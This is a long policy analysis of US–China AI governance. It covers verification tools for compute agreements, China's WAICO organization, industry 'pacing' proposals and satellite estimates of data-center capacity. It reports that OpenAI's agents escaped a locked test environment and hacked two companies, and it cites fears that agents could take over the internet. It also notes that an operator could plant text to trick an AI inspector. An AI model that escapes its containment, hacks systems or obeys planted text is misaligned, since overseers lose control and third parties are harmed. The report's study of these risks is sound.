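MacCarthy and Schonander propose that technical experts from government agencies meet regularly to compare how they test models and how they reduce a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither country would act in exchange for a concession by the other, an approach that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action. The proposal is modeled on the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which each government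 could make because it already favored the policy.

MacCarthy and Schonander also point to the official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, which went badly. The Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted toward politics and trade. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggests seeking agreed red lines in the next phase, but MacCarthy and Schonander consider even that too ambitious. They might accept red lines later, once the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust. If the talks expand to include other countries, they want the resulting forum to remain "rigidly non-regulatory".

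A cluster declaration fits poorly into this plan, which does not list hardware as a topic and would keep export controls out of the talks. Excluding them would be difficult in an exchange of cluster data, since any Chinese entry showing thousands of banned Nvidia chips would raise the question of how the chips reached China.

Their advice seems sound for a first round of talks, but parallel action has limits. A better method for testing models is useful to the country that receives it, whatever the other country does. A government has much less reason to hand over a list of its clusters if it gets none in return. Without reciprocal duties in the nuclear statement, neither government gave the other any way to check that it was keeping its word.

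### Room for a bilateral exchange

These official statements do not rule out a confidential exchange of data with Beijing. Kratsios rejected control by international bodies, which a bilateral exchange would not involve. Even if Trump did say "robust" in Shenzhen, he was talking about measures that "control and stifle" AI, which an exchange of lists would not do. He also met Xi that day. China's foreign ministry says he called for cooperation on "super intelligence", according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), although its account describes no specific safety mechanism. The administration appears to reject global rules while dealing directly with Beijing, which is a consistent position.

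A bilateral exchange would address only some of the American objections. No foreign agency would supervise American companies, but Washington would still need data from them. Officials who want to protect the American lead over China would be sending that data directly to China, and they would still doubt the data they got in return. They would most easily accept an exchange limited to very large sites, because American satellites and intelligence agencies have the best chance of checking those without Chinese help.

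## Beijing's position on international oversight and transparency

China's leaders have called since 2023 for the international governance of AI that Kratsios rejects, and in July 2026 they founded an intergovernmental AI organization in Shanghai. But none of their main proposals would have states report their clusters to an international body or let its staff inspect them.

### Four main texts

In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a longer document released in July 2025, describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind" in Xinhua's translation. On July 16, 2026, China and 28 other states signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Magliveras (2026), a professor of international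 law, has analyzed its main articles. On July 17 Xi restated China's aims at the World AI Conference in Shanghai (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026).

| Text | Reporting by states | Verification or inspection | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, 2023 | Only a general call to exchange information | Only of AI systems, not of states | No mention |
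| Action plan, 2025 | Only sharing of information about threats | Only of AI systems, not of states | Yes, as infrastructure to build |
| WAICO agreement, 2026 | Not among the listed functions | Not among the listed functions | Not among the listed functions |
| Xi's speech, 2026 | No mention | No mention | No mention |

The 2023 initiative is the oldest of these texts and the most ambitious about institutions. In it, China supported discussions at the UN on an international institution to govern AI, which could in principle keep a registry. China also called for tests matched to a system's level of risk, and for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. These are duties for developers, and they concern AI systems, not the chips that run them. The initiative touches on hardware only where China opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive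 measures". Xi announced the initiative one day after the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on AI chips.

By 2025 Beijing was treating computing power as a topic in its own right, but its aim was for countries to have more of it. The action plan calls for faster construction of data centers and computing capacity, especially in developing countries, and for common technical standards for computing power. China proposed these standards to make infrastructure compatible rather than to count it, but they would be useful to a registry because states can't file comparable figures without an agreed unit.

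Xi's 2026 speech contains the strongest language about danger. He wanted governments to ensure that AI is "always under human control", to refine measures against "loss of control", and to set up "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". On this point he is closer than Kratsios to those who want a treaty. But he did not say who would do the monitoring, and he named it alongside laws and regulations, which suggests that he meant each state to monitor AI at home. His specific offers were unrelated to monitoring AI: 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI application centers with six regional groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

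### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 while warning of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members as of August 2026, most of them in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Serbia, but not the United States.

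On November 6, 2026, China's legislature ratified the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that China was the first country to ratify it. The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. The organization had 38 founding members by then, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

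Magliveras describes the WAICO agreement as covering only civilian AI, so any registry WAICO kept would exclude military clusters. Its functions are to match supply and demand for AI among members, help them build capacity, and coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards. Its other functions are to promote joint research and open-source software, advance global governance in line with the UN's work, and cooperate with other organizations. It has a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out, but no inspectorate.

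Chinese officials seem to have wanted to reassure prospective members of the World AI Cooperation Organization that they would have to give up little. 孙 and 周 (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a dispatch for the state news agency Xinhua, reported that joining would not bring "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on any country's AI development. A government that recruits members with this promise is unlikely to follow it with compulsory reporting, even though a duty to declare clusters would not have to restrict development.

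WAICO could acquire such a duty later, because its Council may create subsidiary bodies and China has no veto there. The Council seeks consensus, but if that fails it can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend and 18 votes could be enough. China's partners could therefore outvote it, but many of them joined for training and technology that China supplies and would have little reason to demand data from it. The Council may also accept money from companies if this does not distort the organization's work, so a future registry could depend partly on donations from firms whose clusters it listed.

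The larger problem is that a WAICO registry would leave out American clusters. According to the UN scientific panel's figures, which Tanner and colleagues report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. Even a complete registry would therefore cover at most a quarter of this computing power, nearly all of it Chinese if most other members have as little capacity as SESEC suggests. China would open its own clusters to its partners while learning nothing about American ones.

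### Equality, development and chips

Chinese leaders repeatedly emphasize a central role for the UN, the equal sovereignty of states, the right of every country to develop AI, and opposition to technology blockades. Each of these positions affects what kind of declaration they might accept.

A central role for the UN is compatible with a registry, since the IAEA is part of the UN system and already receives declarations. Magliveras points out that the UN's current work on AI cannot produce binding rules, and that nobody there is discussing a treaty to regulate AI, so for now China can support all of that work without disclosing anything.

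A council whose only initial members are the United States and China, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would contradict what Beijing has told its partners about equal sovereignty. Xi said in Shanghai that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the same audience that a handful of countries could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, which includes China and Russia, have also agreed to coordinate AI rules and standards on the basis of "respecting national sovereignty", as quoted in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. A single threshold for every state would fit these principles better than a two-country council,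 although Chinese officials could still say that intrusive checks violated sovereignty.

The right to develop is mainly an argument against caps. Any limit near present levels would preserve an American advantage of about five to one in large AI supercomputers, and Xi has warned against "new historical injustice in AI". A registry without limits would not preserve that advantage, but Chinese officials, like American ones, could see it as a first step toward caps.

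China's objection to blockades is the hardest to reconcile with a registry, because the blockade covers the chips that states would declare. Xi's call to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" appears to refer to American export controls. An honest list would expose smuggled chips, so Beijing would probably ask for better access to chips in return, which Americans who support the controls would refuse.

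Some evidence of how Beijing reacts to foreign checks on hardware comes from Nvidia's H200, a chip with the same peak computing speed as the H100 but more memory. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants at Fudan University's center for AI governance, cites press reports that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved sales of up to 75,000 chips each to about ten Chinese companies, or some 750,000 in all. US rules from January 2026 required the chips to pass through the United States for testing. The paper says this heightened Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, and that, from Beijing's perspective, accepting such terms could amount to recognizing Washington's authority over the supply chain. Nvidia had still delivered none of the chips when the paper was written.

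The case is imperfect evidence of Beijing's attitude to international oversight, because China also had a commercial motive to hold back. It wants its companies to buy domestic chips, which made up more than 41% of AI accelerator shipments in the country in 2025. The American testing was also one-sided. Inspectors from an international body who visited both countries on the same terms would address part of the objection, but not the fear that they might interfere with the equipment.

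### Openness about intentions

China's attitude to transparency developed around nuclear weapons, long before it had an AI policy. China holds that a state should be open about how it intends to use its forces before anyone asks how many it has. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and its diplomats present this promise as the most meaningful kind of transparency. Its arms-control white papers describe policy at length but do not give the number of its warheads. In 2004 the foreign ministry said only that China had the smallest arsenal of the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

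Chinese officials conclude that a stronger nuclear power should not press a weaker one to reveal its forces, because disclosure does more harm to the weaker side. A small nuclear force deters an attack only if some of it would survive one. If a stronger enemy knew how many missiles there were and where, it could calculate whether a first strike would destroy them all. Without that knowledge, it has to assume that a few would remain. The Chinese arms-control scholar Wu Riqiang argued in 2013 that China's deterrent had long rested on this uncertainty. The United States gives up much less by publishing a total, because it has many warheads on submarines at sea.

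Chinese officials apply the same logic to negotiations. In 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said China would gladly join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia if Washington first cut its arsenal to China's level, but he did not expect that to happen. In August 2025, after Trump had again suggested three-way denuclearization, a foreign ministry spokesman called Chinese participation neither reasonable nor realistic. The government's white paper of November 2025, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, repeats that the countries with the largest arsenals must cut first. It also treats AI, like outer space and cyberspace, as a new field of international security.

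None of the four AI texts applies the nuclear doctrine to clusters, so the connection is an inference. But the two countries' relative positions are similar in both fields. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and China about 600, a ratio of roughly six to one. The ratio for large AI supercomputers is five to one. A Chinese official who reasoned from the nuclear doctrine would expect the United States to disclose first, or would offer a statement of intent instead of a list of clusters.

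China's doctrine of nuclear secrecy may not fit AI clusters well. A data center can't be moved like a missile launcher, and it doesn't protect China by surviving an attack. Its owner also wants customers to know about it. Secrecy about clusters could still have military value if China feared sabotage, or political value if it wanted to hide how far behind it was, but neither motive is as strong as the need to protect a retaliatory force. Beijing could therefore accept disclosure of very large civilian sites without giving up its nuclear doctrine.

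Statements of intent are also of limited use for AI. Other governments cannot verify Xi's assurance that AI will stay under human control, and a later leader could drop it in a day, whereas a large cluster takes many months to build. China does practice another form of openness, in that its companies publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download and run. Foreign researchers can learn a good deal from the weights about what Chinese models can do, but not how many chips trained them or where the next training run will take place.

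China's nuclear record gives little reason to expect it to become more forthcoming as it catches up, although its emphasis on the weaker side would imply that it might. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate of China's stockpile rose from about 320 warheads in 2020 to 600 in 2025, and Beijing did not begin to publish a figure. It has become a little more open about its activities, giving some countries advance notice of a long-range missile test in 2024.

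### The nuclear-risk pledge in Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and pledged a dialogue on nuclear risk. Their declaration contained no new arms-control agreement, according to EconoTimes, so it did not oblige any of them to reduce their weapons, disclose their numbers to the others or admit inspectors. Xinhua's account of Xi's separate meeting with Trump that day, republished in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention nuclear talks.

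The pledge is nevertheless a change in form, because Beijing had refused for years to negotiate cuts with Washington and Moscow and has now agreed to a dialogue that may include all three. A dialogue on risk suits China's doctrine, because participants can avoid giving any numbers while they discuss hotlines, warnings before missile tests and the circumstances in which they would use nuclear weapons. If Beijing treats AI the same way, it will be more willing to discuss accidents and loss of control than to exchange lists of clusters. China has broken off nuclear talks before. In July 2024, it suspended consultations with the United States in response to American arms sales to Taiwan, only eight months after the talks had resumed.

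### Differences among Chinese officials and scholars

Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Western colleagues in Beijing in a statement calling for governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computation or capability. The registers would be domestic rather than international, and the scientists were speaking for themselves. But a domestic register would give Beijing much of the information it would need for a declaration, and prominent scientists could evidently endorse the idea of a register in public.

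The Fudan analysts are more cautious. They see willingness in China to discuss AI safety and stable supply chains, and they think cooperation is promising in the long term, but they see little political or technical basis for broad cooperation on AI any time soon. They also call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity". They would judge Washington by whether it lets China buy chips, while Washington wants to verify what China does with them.

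The visible differences within the Chinese government are of emphasis. The foreign ministry, which signed the WAICO agreement for China, writes about global governance and "healthy, orderly development" in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, released a cooperation plan at a conference the same week. Tanner and colleagues report that the plan covers eight areas, including "intelligent computing". An agency responsible for expanding computing capacity has less reason than a diplomatic one to favor outside supervision of it. It is unknown whether officials argue about this in private.

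### Binding oversight or influence at low cost

China has supported a UN institution, warned about loss of control and created a treaty organization, all of which it would have reason to do if it wanted binding international oversight of AI. Xi has also asked for a global governance framework "at an early date". Magliveras thinks WAICO might issue binding principles, which could influence the UN.

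WAICO is the best evidence against this interpretation. China proposed the organization, hosts it and recruited mostly friendly governments, with no American delegation to object. If Beijing had wanted reporting or inspection, even in a voluntary form, this was the easiest place to introduce them. Beijing instead chose training, standards and technology sharing. Xi also wants the global framework to be "consensus-based", and a framework that needs everyone's agreement would let any government, including China's, refuse a duty to report.

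A more cynical interpretation is that China wants a forum to constrain the United States while giving up little itself. WAICO's listed functions require no disclosure, and its members may leave with a year's notice. There is less evidence that it could constrain the United States, which has not joined and so has no obligations under the agreement. The organization cannot lift export controls or limit American training runs. At most, its members could vote together at the UN and make American policy look isolated.

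Analysts interviewed for the Central European Institute of Asian Studies' *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) describe more ordinary benefits. Veronika Blablová sees WAICO mostly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. She expects it to widen China's circle of partners, give it regular supporters at the UN and open markets for Chinese AI. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 thinks the officials WAICO trains and the standards it sets will make Chinese approaches to governance seem normal. These explanations fit the agreement's functions better than either binding oversight or a plan to restrain Washington. They also explain why China would so quickly ratify an agreement that requires so little of it.

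Beijing has been silent on declarations, but it might still accept a reciprocal one. Under China's nuclear doctrine, the weaker side should avoid disclosing alone, and China would be doing that if it filed with WAICO, because the United States would not file a list in return. China already files declarations under several arms-control treaties, so it has no general objection to the practice. An offer from Washington to exchange lists of the largest civilian sites would test Beijing's position much better than another speech, but the Trump administration has not publicly made one.

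## The case for preparing verification before any agreement

Some people want the United States and China to develop ways of checking each other's AI computing before either commits to anything, so that an agreement is possible if both later want one. Supporters include the heads of rival AI companies and analysts who also favor tighter export controls on China.

### The July 2026 letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They argued that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to "support an international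 effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for a coordinated slowdown.

The letter's website listed 1,171 signatures at one point. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a higher number the day after publication, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on August 2. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted in support, according to Fist and Khan in *Should we pace AI self improvement*.

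The timing probably helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

The signatories' statement shows that many people who build AI want a slowdown to be possible, but it does not ask anyone to slow down. It is also little evidence of whether they would accept a duty to declare their employers' clusters, because it doesn't mention China, chips or clusters, and a person could sign it while opposing every kind of registry.

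### A qualified yes from the Institute for Progress

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the letter's case and responded with 23 recommendations. It agrees that companies are automating more of their research. It notes that the length of software tasks that models can complete has doubled about every seven months, and cites a simple forecast that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. It is less sure that this automation has sped up AI progress overall. Anthropic's own tests suggested a faster trend, but as of August 2026, tests by the research group Epoch AI did not.

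IFP's analysts find the dangers plausible but hard to measure. Models might help attackers before anyone has built defenses, escape their developers' control, or give one company far too much power. The analysts call the word "pacing" vague and offer a narrower meaning, in which government and industry agree in advance on thresholds for which kinds of automated research are too risky. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and chips to safety work or to serving customers. Under this approach, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP does not recommend committing to such thresholds now.

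The case for developing verification tools follows from this narrower aim. The threat of legal action might be enough to enforce a limit within one country, but in an agreement between countries each side would gain by cheating, so each would need proof that the other was complying. IFP thinks governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut down data centers. With better tools, they could restrict a few dangerous activities and leave the rest alone.

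MIRI's researchers hold much the same view of the existing tools but would send in inspectors now. That is reasonable for someone who expects ASI to kill everyone, but someone who thinks the danger is uncertain and the benefits of AI are large has reason to invest in better tools before signing an agreement.

### What four tools could confirm

IFP lists four kinds of tool that it wants developed. None of them is mature.

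**Power metering.** Meters on a data center's electrical equipment would record how much power it draws over time. Training usually uses more power than running a finished model, and produces large peaks as thousands of chips work in step. Early evidence suggests that telling the two apart may be trivial when the operator isn't trying to hide anything. A meter could also expose a false declaration. If a state declared 10,000 H100s, which need about 10 megawatts, and the site drew 30, inspectors would have reason to investigate. But a low reading wouldn't prove that there were few chips, since some could be idle, and no reading would show what a model is learning. Operators might also disguise training as ordinary use or tamper with the meter. IFP considers it an open question whether metering would still work against deliberate disguise.

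Modern AI chips can already report some facts about the code they are running in a form that is hard to fake, as with Nvidia's Confidential Computing, and chipmakers could make such features much stronger. Inspectors could then confirm that a declared chip was running the approved software without seeing the owner's data. However, each report covers only the chip that produced it, so it would not tell inspectors about older chips without the feature or chips in another building. Both governments would also have to trust whoever designed the mechanism, and Chinese fears of hidden backdoors in Nvidia's H200 suggest that Beijing would not readily trust an American designer.

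**Spot checks.** An operator would keep a record of the work its cluster did, and an automated system would run a small random part of it again to see whether the results matched. IFP compares this to a tax audit, which deters fraud without anyone checking every receipt. Suppose the system repeats 1% of the recorded pieces of work and always notices a false one. The chance of catching an operator who falsified *n* pieces is then about

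1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 10% for ten false pieces and 95% for three hundred. Spot checks could therefore confirm that a declared cluster mostly did what its owner said, though not that it never did anything else. They would also miss any work that the operator left off the record, so inspectors would need a meter or another source to show that the record accounted for all the cluster's activity.

**AI inspectors.** Both sides would let a trusted AI system read the code, data and logs that neither wants the other to see. The system would give a minimal answer, such as that the agreement was not breached, and its memory would then be wiped. Only this one of the four could judge the purpose of a training run, for instance by checking whether the data included dangerous virology research. It is also the easiest to doubt, because the operator could plant text that tricks the inspector or show it false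 records, and the two governments would first have to agree on a model that neither had rigged. IFP expects a constant contest between tricks and defenses, and would rely on several tools whose answers have to agree.

IFP's analysts say that all four tools work only if each side is confident that the other has no large unreported data centers, and they leave the search for those to intelligence agencies. Their plan thus assumes that states will report their clusters but doesn't recommend that they do.

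Most of the tools are also designed to check how a cluster is used, whereas a basic declaration gives its location and size, which inspectors can check by visiting and counting. The lack of mature tools is therefore a good reason to postpone a limit on training, but a much weaker reason to postpone a list of the largest sites.

### Who would build the tools

IFP says that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, even by optimistic measures. They also lack equipment for testing their ideas, because one modern server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million.

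IFP proposes a consortium of AI companies, donors and the US government to pay for research, share test hardware and eventually build a data center where all the verification tools work together. It also proposes a contest in which each team would get a small cluster, sign mock agreements with the others about how to use it, and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching others who cheat. The contest would reveal weaknesses that a friendly trial would miss, although IFP admits that no contest could match the effort a major intelligence service would make against a real treaty.

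IFP also concedes that other governments may trust the tools less if Washington helps to build them. Ideally, several governments would take part or at least observe, but IFP considers speed more important. The risk is that Beijing could refuse to install the finished tools, which would make them useless for an agreement with China. Beijing would be more likely to trust the word of a Chinese engineer who had worked on them from the start than any American test result. IFP does suggest that the two countries use the dialogue announced in September 2026 to discuss which tools they would use, and whether each side or a third party should do the auditing, but this would not involve China in developing the tools.

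### Whether extending the American lead defeats the purpose

Seven of the 23 recommendations are about extending the American lead. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times China's AI computing power and that American models are about eight months ahead. (The UN panel's ratio of five to one covers only the 500 largest AI supercomputers.) Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the ratio above 100 to one and add several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models might add another seven months. In the best case, the lead would exceed two years.

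Like Anthropic, IFP argues that a longer lead would give American companies time to be careful and American diplomats more leverage. It also sees a practical advantage for verification. If China could not get the equipment to make advanced chips, American companies would produce nearly all of the world's AI chips, and the Commerce Department could build a chip registry from their sales records. This is the plan's closest equivalent to a cluster registry, but the US government would maintain it, and no state would declare anything.

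The same controls would make a Chinese declaration less likely, because an honest one would expose smuggled chips. IFP supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require AI chips to verify their location to prevent smuggling. Chinese officials would almost certainly notice that this tool for enforcing export controls resembles the tools offered to them for mutual verification. China has already called the campaign for pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, published in September 2026.

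A long lead might also weaken Washington's interest in an agreement. With a two-year lead, American companies could slow down for most of that time without Chinese consent. Washington would need China's cooperation only as the lead ran out, when it would have less to bargain with. IFP's analysts accept that the lead can't last. They think the computation needed for a given capability may be falling at least tenfold each year, so Chinese companies would eventually gain dangerous capabilities, and that theft of a model could erase the lead suddenly.

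They cite American–Soviet nuclear verification as evidence that rivals can cooperate. Shared guidelines for risky research could probably survive a dispute over chips more easily than a declaration of clusters, because the guidelines would not require either side to reveal its hardware.

### What company leaders proposed

The companies' leaders became more specific in the autumn. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because AI now helps to build its successors. He also feared that a more capable group of agents, as badly behaved as OpenAI's had been in July, could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. He proposed three steps:

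- AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", bearing in mind how hard it is to verify compliance.

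Dario Amodei does not want to halt training, but he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He would still limit any American slowdown to the length of the lead over China, according to passages quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI, and that his recommendations inflame tensions with the country whose help the United States most needs.

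In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own development, and pacing of the most advanced models. Amodei still wanted to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei endorsed the same three chip-control bills that IFP supports.

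On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on those limits, with safeguards required before each increase. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text, as a common measure; lower is better. He also published OpenAI's own figures, although he knew they would show competitors where the company stood, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

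Neither Amodei's three steps nor his five principles for legislation include declaring clusters to an international body. Altman and Brockman's limits apply to what models can do, not to the chips that train them. Capabilities may be closer to what people fear, but they are harder for a foreign government to check. A satellite can photograph a data center, but without access to the model, outsiders have to rely on the perplexity score the company reports.

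Embedded evaluators would have that access, and they would see far more than any cluster registry would contain. A company that lets outsiders watch how it trains its models will find it harder to argue that an address and a chip count are too sensitive to share with anyone. But an evaluator invited into Anthropic cannot replace an inspector whom Beijing trusts. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether even Americans should rely on such arrangements, asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself and pointing out that the company proposing the plan is currently winning the race.

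### Preparation as a way of never deciding

Governments could keep preparing to verify an agreement without ever committing to one. Verification research has no natural end, because someone can always think of a new way to cheat, and a government that dislikes an agreement can always say that the tools need more work. Meanwhile, companies keep building clusters. Officials could fund a consortium, hold a contest and discuss auditing with China for years without disclosing the location of any chips.

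Defenders of preparation can point to nuclear testing, where research on verification came before agreement. IFP's model is Project Vela, an American program to detect Soviet nuclear tests. The Pentagon's research agency began it in 1959, four years before the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. When the politics changed after the Cuban missile crisis, negotiators already had research to draw on.

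But the three governments signed the treaty before the first Vela satellites were in orbit, without waiting for finished tools. They also left out underground tests, because they could not agree on inspections to tell small explosions from earthquakes. Seismologists got much better at telling them apart over the following decades, but a ban on all tests did not open for signature until 1996 and has never entered into force. Research made agreement possible only where governments already wanted one. The consortium that IFP proposes would set dates for having its tools ready, but the plan sets no deadline for Washington or Beijing to decide whether to use them.

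## What each government can already learn about the other's clusters

The better Washington and Beijing can find and measure each other's large clusters from outside, the less each would reveal by declaring its own, and the easier it would be for the other to catch a false declaration. What their intelligence agencies have found is secret, but independent researchers have published a lot about the largest sites, and both governments can read it.

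### The public inventories

An early inventory, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), collected public data on more than 500 systems. The most detailed inventory today is Epoch AI's database of AI data centers, which checks public data against satellite images and building permits. It launched in November 2025 with 13 American sites and now covers 99, most of them in the United States. Together, the 99 sites have room for 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment.

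Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Coverage was 44% in September, with 13 fewer sites, according to the *AI data centers* page. It has risen slowly, presumably because companies kept installing chips at sites outside the database. The missing capacity isn't necessarily secret, since Epoch AI looks for big sites first and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024.

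The table shows the largest known site in the United States, which is also the largest in the world, and three of the largest in China.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Power for computing (megawatts) | Estimated H100-equivalents | Likely chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | Possibly ByteDance | 221 | 123,000 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
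| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | Mostly Huawei Ascend 910C |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | Alibaba | 169 | 32,000 | Nvidia H20 |

China's largest site appears to be the one in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* entry, and Colossus 2 has 12 times its estimated computing capacity. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, searched China's main data center hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Huawei's Horinger data center, which were the Ulanqab site and another Huawei site in Wuhu. Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not they are networked, so a site in the table may hold more than one cluster.

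Press reports describe Chinese sites that could change this ranking. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data center and switched on part of it. The report relies on one unnamed person. At Ulanqab's ratio of chips to power, a full gigawatt would support about 550,000 H100-equivalents. TechNode (2026) cites unnamed sources who say DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. The energy company Envision says its new campus in Ulanqab can produce more AI output than any other single data center in the world, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). None of these reports establishes how many chips are running.

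### From a photograph to a number of chips

Satellites can photograph Chinese sites as easily as American ones. Analysts recognize a modern AI data center by its cooling equipment, its rows of backup generators and its electrical substation, which together distinguish it from a warehouse or factory. They then count the cooling units, because the chips turn electricity into heat that the building has to get rid of. In simplified form, Epoch AI calculates:

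power for computing = number of cooling units × capacity of each ÷ allowance for other sources of heat

number of chips = power for computing ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

The first step works fairly well. For one Google building in Omaha, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But an estimate can be far off if its analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

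The second step is weaker because overhead photographs don't show which chips are inside. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye left out one zone whose buildings had too little cooling for AI servers. They estimated that the four remaining finished buildings could supply 286 megawatts. They concluded that three of the four were running, based partly on colored streaks from moving fans and what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page, the group also assumed that about 76% of the racks were occupied, a figure reported for the whole district. Cottier and Bye then inferred the chip models from what Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated a total of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

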